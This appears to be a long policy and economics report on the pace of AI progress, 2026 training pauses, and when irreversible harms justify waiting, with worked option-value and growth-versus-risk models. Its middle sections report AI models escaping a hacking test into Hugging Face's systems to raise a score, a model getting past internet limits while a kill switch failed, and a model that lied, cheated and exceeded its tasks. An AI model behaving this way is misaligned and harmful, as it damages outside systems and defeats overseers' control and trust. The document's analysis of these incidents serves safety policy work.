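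Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Models with about the same loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares two such OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss may now also be changing without a matching change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain why loss broke its trend while broader capability indices did not.

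### AI research inside the AI companies

Favaro and Clark report that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase, according to Fortune (2026).

Work at OpenAI has changed just as quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher by coding-agent use made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning remained a tiny share of what the agents did. OpenAI also expects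 computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt to measure progress itself, rather than code or running time. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable methods gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

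Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the labour. Capability grows through both better software and more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If improving software depends equally on labour and experiments, and experiments don't increase, tripling its pace takes nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the figure at perhaps ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12 times, though METR gave these little weight.

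Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic is also a reason to expect a slower pace. For progress to be four times as fast as it originally was, software would have to improve seven times as fast, which requires 49 times the labour even before ideas become harder to find. AI could supply that labour if it kept improving quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's findings as showing no clear bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far.

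The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), doubts that coding agents caused the acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models didn't begin improving faster until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic's may have been a delayed effect of reasoning models. Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

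### Work that is hard to check

Automatically marked tests may exaggerate how close AI is to running research by itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

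Epoch AI found a similar weakness in November 2026 when it tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when staff graded it against that standard. Work of that quality can save an employee a lot of time, but someone has to find and fix its mistakes.

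These results are evidence against the idea that AI can already do research without people. They are weaker evidence against acceleration, since OpenAI's researchers get a lot of use out of agents even though they often have to correct them.

### Adoption, productivity and jobs

The wider economy has changed much less than the AI companies have. In the August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Americans used generative AI for at most 3.5% of their working hours. Even if it had tripled their output in those hours, the result would have been a one-time increase of only 7% in total output. Christiano's slow takeoff requires growth of 19% a year for four years.

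The best studies of workers are from 2025, before the agents that transformed OpenAI's research. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their time and had no detectable effect on pay or hours.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports a less reassuring result from American payroll data. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. AI is a plausible cause, but hiring in technology was also falling for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. The low overall unemployment rate can hide such an effect.

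OpenAI's experience shows how short the delay can be when conditions are good. Its researchers adopted agents within about eight months, but they write software, know the models well and work for the company that makes them. Hospitals have none of these advantages, and the history of electric motors suggests that their gains will take longer. Adoption by AI developers matters most to the transition view, though, because a feedback loop in AI research could run even if hospitals adopt AI slowly.

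### Which position the evidence favours

Measurements of AI capability give the transition view real but limited support. Progress has sped up, and AI probably contributes to the speed-up at Anthropic, but a twofold increase is far from an explosion. An explosion would be confirmed if the pace kept rising after reasoning models had spread to every leading company. Nobody has yet determined whether the increase so far is part of a continuing rise or a one-time step.

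The figures on jobs and productivity favour the correctable-accumulation view about speed, but they are only weak evidence against the transition view, under which the economy would also look ordinary shortly before the change. For example, if today's calm labour market had a 95% chance under the correctable-accumulation view and an 80% chance under the transition view, someone who began at 50% should raise the probability of the correctable-accumulation view only to 54%.

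Fast progress in AI capability with slow social effects also fits the accumulation-to-collapse view, since people could lose influence while output and employment still looked healthy. The fall in young people's employment might be an early sign of this process, or a harm that retraining and new jobs will repair. Researchers can't tell which from the size of the fall alone. They would have to find out whether the young workers recover and whether people who lose work to AI keep enough political influence to demand help.

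## Evidence on whether AI development can be halted or undone

The speed of a change doesn't show whether people could stop it if they wanted to. OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their own work several times in 2026, which is the best evidence so far about whether AI companies can stop. How much a halt achieves depends on what has already happened. Switching off a product is far easier than recalling a model that thousands of people have copied, or reviving a skill that nobody has practised for ten years.

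### What undoing would take

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company suspended its staff's access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. Customers can make withdrawal harder. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it complained so much that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

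Released weights are much harder to recall, because everyone with a copy would have to delete it. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating. This is the clearest case in AI of something that can't be undone in practice. Few people use that model today because better ones have replaced it, but a model that could help someone make a weapon might stay useful for that purpose however old it got.

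Stopping a training run takes minutes, and developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can restart with little loss. Ending a training programme also means giving up the chips and letting the staff go, and they take what they know with them. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in 2020, and many of the engineers continued the same work there.

People can reverse economic dependence only if they have an alternative. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU cut that share to about 19% by 2024, but it paid very high prices for gas from elsewhere, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros to protect households and firms. A business that relies on one AI supplier could similarly switch to another. Giving up AI altogether would be harder, since the business would have to hire and train people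 while competing with firms that had kept it.

An army that gives up a weapon needs a substitute, or some assurance that its enemies will give it up too. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, and members destroyed tens of millions of mines. Russia never joined, and after it invaded Ukraine, five members that border it (Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states) decided to leave. Armies that rely on AI to find targets or shoot down drones would face the same problem, because they could not safely return to slower methods while an enemy kept using AI.

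Lost skills come back only as fast as people can learn them from someone who still has them. Britain went so long without designing a nuclear submarine that many of its experienced designers had left by the time it began the Astute class. The first boat was years late, and the builders needed help from engineers in the United States, which had never stopped building submarines. AI may erode skills quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had got used to AI assistance during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the AI was introduced, though other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. If every country automated the same work, no country would have experts to help others relearn it, as American engineers helped Britain.

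The halts of 2026 tested only the easiest kinds of reversal, such as reversing a product release or a training run, which an AI company can do by itself. The company cannot restore skills that a hospital has lost or methods that an army has given up.

### The pauses of 2026

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a coming model was very good at hacking |
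| **Anthropic, summer** | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one of them during a British government test |
| **OpenAI, September** | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got past the limits on its internet access |
| **OpenAI, September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Poor results in safety tests |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

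Leading companies can evidently stop for a while. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers halted many research tasks right after a break-in and reopened them one at a time. In mid-August, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring also took a lot of computing power, about a fifth as much as the work it checked.

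Technical control was less reliable. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in the September incident, although OpenAI still halted training. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October.

The training pauses did not stop new products. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models later that month, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 29 September, with training still paused, the company presented new products to developers.

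OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to launch the model in October. In tests, the model had reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. But a company that shelves a model keeps what it learned from building it and can use that in the next one.

Some people had expected investors to prevent any stop. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Gardels quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that investors would fire him if he ran an AI company and refused to release another system until he knew how to control it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. That is some evidence that investors will tolerate caution,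 but they may accept a six-week delay and still reject a stop with no end date.

### How much time a pause buys

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has estimated how much Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. On that estimate, each day of delay postpones those capabilities by between one and two hours. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one stage of one model while its researchers kept working, and pretraining can use whatever they have discovered by the time it begins in January.

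Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on new capabilities. Lifland estimates that if it did this throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Repeated waits can therefore add up to a longer delay than a single wait.

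These estimates come from a model of how AI might automate its own development, and they would change if that model were wrong about what limits progress. They also measure only time, whereas Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its weights from theft and to improve alignment. If the delay prevented a theft, it would be worth far more than two or three days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risk very small. If he is right, American companies could use up their entire lead by being cautious and still fall far short of the time needed, which is why he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

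None of the pauses showed what a company would do if a rival used the time to overtake it. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training over the summer, so neither had much chance to get ahead of the other, and each decided for itself when to restart. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

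Outsiders also cannot easily distinguish a pause from ordinary scheduling. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wonders whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replies that someone on the staff would expose a sham. That is a reasonable hope for a company where many employees want AI to slow down, but not for a secret military project.

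Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic has similarly said that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, really wanted to slow down.

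### Two older cases of restraint

Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until it was safer and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. For years afterwards nobody else announced such a birth, although several American start-ups said in 2025 that they wanted to develop the technique.

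The norm survived a violation partly because people gave up little by obeying it. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos instead of editing them, and no government expected to lose a war by waiting.

Biological weapons are a less encouraging case. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks within a few years. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted a military cause only in 1992.

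Nixon's decision to end the US biological weapons programme shows that a great power can dismantle a working weapons programme without waiting for its rival. But the United States gave up little, since biological weapons are unpredictable in battle and it still had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up advanced AI would lose much more.

AI researchers might still create a norm like the one on germline editing for a single practice, such as letting an AI system build its successor without human supervision. But He Jiankui's violation directly affected three children (the third was born later), whereas on the transition view one violation in AI could affect everyone. A secret AI project might also need far fewer people than the Soviet programme did, although its electricity use would be harder to hide.

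### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get a higher score. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, concluded that the models were chasing a score, not following a longer-term plan.

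The incident was close to an ideal warning because the victim noticed quickly, the company responsible admitted what had happened, and a danger that people had mostly discussed in theory had now occurred.

Companies reacted within weeks. OpenAI isolated its riskier work from the internet and told staff to pause suspicious activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Anthropic, whose models had also gained access to outside systems without permission, blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow frontier AI if necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma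 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The new precautions did not prevent another escape in September. That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the models began hacking outside systems.

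Federal law hardly changed. In mid-September Congress had three AI bills but had not set a date to vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A coalition that included the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards (ARI, 2026). Talks between the parties had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

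The White House preferred a voluntary accord, which six companies signed on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire outside auditors and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord adds no regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed that month to share information about AI dangers, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. Two months later Amodei was still proposing federal legislation, and Lotz reported that states had led AI regulation so far.

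Opinion remained divided after the incident. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow it. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people wanted to stop American progress because the country was well ahead of China. A warning can strengthen the case for racing if people read it as a sign of how powerful the technology is. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 alarmed Americans, and the US government then spent much more on missiles and science.

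### Whether a warning would come in time

Perhaps the July incident was too small. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that binding international rules on frontier AI are close to impossible today and may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. It points to the Chernobyl accident, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. Hiroshima is a counterexample, since the attempt to control the bomb failed even after people had seen what it could do. Chatham House also warns that a crisis tends to produce bad rules if nobody has prepared good ones.

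The head of one AI company told Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case, because governments would not otherwise step in before a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Russell thinks waiting for such a disaster is a mistake. He predicts in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* that people would respond by saying "shut it down" and the trillions invested in AI would go to waste. Public demand for a complete shutdown might restrain AI development more than anything does now, but it would not necessarily lead to rules that made AI safer.

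Past responses to crises also took time. Governments adopted a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. Bank regulators took about two years after the collapse of Lehman Brothers to agree on new capital rules, then gave banks most of a decade to comply. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years, so rules written in response to one generation of systems could apply to a very different one by the time they take effect.

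Russell describes a point when the time left before people lose control of AI becomes shorter than the time they need to learn to control it. Most people he talks to think that point has already passed. This is their opinion, and it is as hard to check as Kokotajlo's point of no return. If they are right, a disaster tomorrow would come too late for a purely technical solution, and people would have to slow AI down to gain time.

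A calculation with invented numbers shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that recoverable disasters happen at random, on average *w* times a year, and irreversible ones *c* times a year. After the first recoverable disaster, governments need *R* years to remove the irreversible danger. The chance that the warning comes first and the response is finished in time is

*w* / (*w* + *c*) × e^(−*cR*)

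If recoverable disasters happen once a year on average, irreversible ones happen once a decade, and governments take two years to respond, there is a 74% chance that a recoverable disaster comes first and governments respond to that warning before an irreversible one. If AI developed ten times as fast and both kinds of disaster became ten times as frequent, a warning would still come first 91% of the time, but the chance of responding in time would fall to 12%. Even at that speed, the chance would be 71% if governments had rules ready and needed only three months to respond.

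Warnings may also become less frequent as AI improves. A system that behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed would cause few small disasters beforehand, a danger Christiano described in his account of influence-seeking AI. A gradual loss of human influence might never cause an event that people recognise as a disaster. Redwood's finding about the Hugging Face attack is mildly reassuring about the first danger, because a system that is only chasing a score on the current test has little reason to wait for a better opportunity. Its failures are therefore more likely to appear while people can still correct them.

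## When to act if the harm may be irreversible

Governments have to decide what to allow before they know how harmful AI will be or how much of the harm they could undo. Economists began to analyse such decisions in the 1970s, when the usual question was whether to build on wild land.

### The value of waiting to learn

A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot get the valley back, but if it leaves the valley alone, it can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and, separately, Henry (*Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, 1974) showed that if people will soon know more about what the valley is worth, keeping it has extra value because the government can still use what it learns. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step.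 It exists even for a government that is not averse to risk.

The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment gains 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that the system proves harmful in the second period and costs 60 instead. A government that waits gets nothing in the first period, but learns whether the system is harmful before it decides. If nobody can undo deployment, the two choices are worth

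deploying now: 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 6

waiting: 0.8 × 10 = 8

If the government can withdraw the system without loss, it never pays the 60, and deploying now is worth 10 + 8 = 18.

| | Nobody can undo deployment | Withdrawal is free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Deploy now** | 6 | 18 |
| **Wait and learn** | 8 | 8 |

Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that economists use "option value" for two different quantities. In this example, one is the net advantage of waiting, 8 − 6 = 2. The other is the value of learning for a government that has already decided to wait. Without new information, deploying in the second period would be worth 8 − 12 = −4, so the government would never deploy and get nothing. Learning is therefore worth the full 8.

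Irreversibility alone is not a sufficient reason to wait. Waiting gives up a guaranteed gain of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 12, so if the chance of harm were below one in six, deploying at once would be better even though nobody could undo it. When even partial withdrawal is possible, deploying now is still better as long as withdrawal reduces the harm from 60 to less than 50.

On the correctable-accumulation view, most AI products belong in the right-hand column of the table, while on the transition view, the most advanced systems belong in the left-hand column. The accumulation-to-collapse view is harder to place because, on that view, society starts in the right-hand column and moves to the left-hand one without noticing.

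### A rival who does not wait

The example so far has only one decision-maker. Now suppose that a rival deploys the system anyway with probability *q* while the first government waits. In that case the first government faces the expected loss of 12 and gains nothing, so waiting is worth

8 × (1 − *q*) − 12 × *q* = 8 − 20*q*

At *q* = 0.1, the value of waiting is 6, the same as deploying now. A 10% chance that the rival won't hold back is therefore enough to remove the advantage of waiting, even though nobody in this example cuts corners on safety, unlike the developers in the race game. An agreement that reduced *q* from 0.3 to 0.05 would raise the value of waiting from 2 to 7 and make it the better choice again.

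With these numbers, waiting is better only with coordination, but less coordination is needed when the danger is greater. If the chance of harm were 50%, deploying now would be worth −15, and waiting would be better until *q* reached about 57%. A government that thinks disaster is likely should therefore wait even if it trusts its rival very little, while one that thinks the danger is moderate needs firm assurances before it waits.

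### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change before people know what harm it will do, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Leaded petrol shows how hard change becomes later. Oil companies began selling it in 1923, and carmakers and refiners then designed engines and plants around it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Leaded petrol is a weaker example of people not knowing the harm early on, because some doctors warned about the lead in the 1920s.

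The dilemma is a problem for the option-value argument, which assumes that people learn while they wait. If they can learn about a system only by using it, waiting in the example is worth nothing and deploying now is worth 6. Suppose instead that research during the wait would detect a harmful system with probability *s* and never flag a safe one. Waiting is then worth 12*s* − 4, which is more than 6 only if *s* is above 83%. Detection that reliable would be hard to achieve, because some AI models can recognise a safety test and behave differently in it.

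Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose faults show up quickly and are easy to correct, and keeping alternatives available, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. In the example, making deployment fully reversible raises the value of the best choice from 8 to 18, so reversibility is worth up to 10. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to government. They argue that the state should build its capacity to govern advanced AI now, because rules made too early may be badly designed and rules made too late may not work.

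### Regulation can be irreversible too

A power station that installs filters cannot get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that such irreversible costs give a government a reason to wait before it regulates, whereas irreversible damage gives it a reason to act early.

In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tonnes a year. Each tonne in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the stock decays annually. The damage avoided is worth $2.5 billion today, so an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours acting at once. But in ten years the government will learn whether the true damage is $10 or $30 a tonne, and if it is $10 the policy isn't worth its cost. Waiting is slightly better, though small changes in the assumptions reverse the result.

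| Assumption | Better choice | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic case | Wait | $87 million |
| Pollution decays at 1% a year, not 2% | Act now | $162 million |
| Damage will be $0 or $40, not $10 or $30 | Wait | $506 million |
| Government can recover 90% of the policy's cost | Act now | $98 million |

More uncertainty favours waiting here because the average damage stays the same, while a government that acted early has more to regret if the damage proves low. This reasoning holds only if the policy will still be available in ten years. If a point of no return passes before then, as the transition view implies it might, the government can no longer adopt the policy.

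AI rules can also do permanent harm. A ban may scatter a research team, and an expensive licence may protect large companies by keeping competitors from starting. Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. The European Union tightened its approval process for genetically modified crops around 2000, and 25 years later its farmers were growing only one, a maize that regulators had approved in 1998. By contrast, a government can easily repeal a duty to report accidents. The last row of the table suggests that governments can reasonably adopt rules of this kind early, on weaker evidence than a ban would need.

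### Nordhaus and Weitzman

The best-known dispute about timing in climate economics was between William Nordhaus of Yale and Martin Weitzman of Harvard. Nordhaus built a model that linked the economy and the climate, and used it to calculate the best price for emissions. In *A Question of Balance* (2008), the price starts at about $7 per tonne of carbon dioxide and rises to about $25 by 2050 and $55 by 2100. It starts low because the worst damage comes late, when people will probably be richer, and because money invested elsewhere grows in the meantime. At an interest rate of 4%, it is worth spending only about $20 today to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now. Nordhaus's later estimates were higher, but the price still rose gradually.

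Weitzman objected in 2009 that the main reason to act was the small chance of extreme warming, which has little effect on calculations based on the likely outcomes. His argument depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10, a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. Statisticians say that a distribution like this, where the probability falls slowly, has a fat tail. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the total would be only about 1.1, and the extreme losses would add little to it. Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the climate leaves a fat tail, because nobody has observed enough extreme warming to show that its probability falls faster.

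Nordhaus replied that the result also requires people to be willing to give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of extinction, and that they don't behave that way about asteroids. He thought governments could learn and change course before the worst happened.

Applied to AI, Nordhaus's approach would mean modest charges or liability at first, with stricter rules as evidence of damage grows. That suits harms such as those from biased hiring software. Nordhaus also tested for economic signs that an AI-driven explosion in growth was approaching, and reported in 2021 that most of the tests were negative. Weitzman had listed runaway computer systems among possible catastrophes other than climate change. His reasoning supports spending money now on ways to detect and stop a dangerous system, even if disaster is unlikely.

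Weitzman's argument is hard to use on its own because it applies to several catastrophes at once, and AI might help prevent some of them, such as pandemics. But Nordhaus's answer to it depends on having time to change course, which is much less certain for AI than for the climate. A charge that rises by 3% a year is too slow for systems whose abilities double in months.

### How fast to adopt AI

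In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that spreads through the economy one sector at a time. The technology raises growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors cannot go back to the old technology. Their example is schools, which may be unable to stop using chatbots even if the chatbots harm learning.

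Society in this model becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster. If the initial probability that a disaster will ever happen is *μ*, and one that is coming arrives at a rate of *λ* a year, the probability after *t* quiet years is

*μe*^(−*λt*) / (*μe*^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*)

Acemoglu and Lensman use a *μ* of 20% and a *λ* of 5%, so if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster then reduce the probability that one is coming from 20% to about 8%, and forty reduce it to about 3%. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology could not abandon it, and that the damage in each sector would be one to five times what the sector produces with the technology. The best path is then to adopt slowly at first, starting with the least dangerous sectors, and to speed up later. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, full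 adoption takes about 40 years.

If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. Most of its benefits also lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. This result holds only if the damage from a disaster exceeds the technology's output. If the damage is smaller, faster growth favours faster adoption.

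In the model, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but cannot change which sectors go first. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-made disinformation that does great harm to democracy, and would adopt early even with the tax. In such cases, a temporary ban on AI use in the most dangerous sectors can work better.

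The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Two of their assumptions matter especially for AI: that no rival country will adopt the technology regardless, and that a year without disaster is always evidence of safety. The second assumption fails if harms accumulate unseen, or if a system behaves well until it is strong enough to cause harm successfully. The model also leaves out Collingridge's dilemma, because it assumes that society learns at the same rate however few sectors use the technology.

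A later model, in Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), restores it. The model assumes that people learn both by waiting and by using a technology more widely, and that nobody can reverse an expansion. A company decides how fast to expand. It knows at least as much as the regulator but takes more risk than society would want, because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator caps the technology's scale and changes the cap as evidence arrives.

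They prove that this adaptive speed limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly how reckless it is. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it ran the project itself. If the company goes up to the limit, the regulator gets what it would have chosen. If the company stops short, it must have learned something bad enough to deter even a risk-taker, so the slower pace is good for society too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy halfway, which isn't true of the alternatives that give the same guarantee.

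The proof does not show where to set the cap or how to enforce it, and the model has only one company. Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause in large AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The Hugging Face break-in the following month was contained quickly, so it doesn't refute them, but it is the sort of evidence that would tighten an adaptive limit.

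### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

risk per year × value of a year of life ≤ growth per year

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, so the left side starts at 6% and using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and they should stop when the value reaches 10.

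How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all with either value of *γ*.

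Jones's second model has a single risk at adoption. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting for different benefits.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1.01** | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

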